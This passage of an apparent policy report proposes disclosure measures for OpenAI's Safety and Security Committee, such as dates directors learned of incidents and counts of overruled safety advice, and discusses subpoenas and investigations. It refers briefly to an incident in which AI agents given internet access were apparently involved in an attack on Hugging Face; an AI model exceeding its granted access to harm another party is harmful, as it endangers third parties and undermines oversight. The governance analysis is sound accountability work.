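| When directors first heard of each serious incident, and from whom | Soon after staff noticed it | After the press reported it |
| How often executives overruled their safety advisers, and whether directors knew | Directors asked about each case | Directors learned of it later or not at all |

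Even the first line would help a great deal. Suppose an effective committee would change about one release in five. If it reviewed 15 releases, the chance that it would change none of them is 0.8^15, or about 4%. A published figure of zero would therefore be good evidence that something was wrong. With no figure published, as now, readers can't draw a conclusion either way. The calculation assumes that managers don't learn from earlier objections. If they do, an effective committee could have fewer reasons to object over time, so the numbers need a short explanation beside them.

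A committee could also manipulate a count by asking for small, pointless delays. The second line of the table guards against that, because a committee would be embarrassed to report a two-week delay in which nobody did anything. Dates are the hardest to manipulate. If OpenAI published the date the SSC first heard about the agents' internet access, readers could compare it with the timeline above.

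Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI for much of this information, including details of the SSC's involvement in the decisions that led to the Hugging Face attack and specific figures for the money, staff and technology supporting the committee. It also wants to know whether the company gave the committee more help after the incidents. Nolan (2026) observes in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* that AI companies alone currently decide what the public learns about their safety incidents.

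That may change, because several authorities can demand documents. Besides Alabama's subpoena, California's attorney general is investigating the Hugging Face incident, and the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US consumer protection law, demanded records from OpenAI and Anthropic in October, according to *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review of OpenAI's first year after restructuring. Minutes and emails could show when the SSC learned of each warning, as Boeing's records did for its directors.

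Companies could protect sensitive details and let directors speak frankly by publishing six months late and leaving out names. California's agreement with OpenAI also lets the attorney general hire experts at the nonprofit's expense. An expert could read the SSC's papers in confidence and publish a page on whether the committee received warnings in time and what it did about them.
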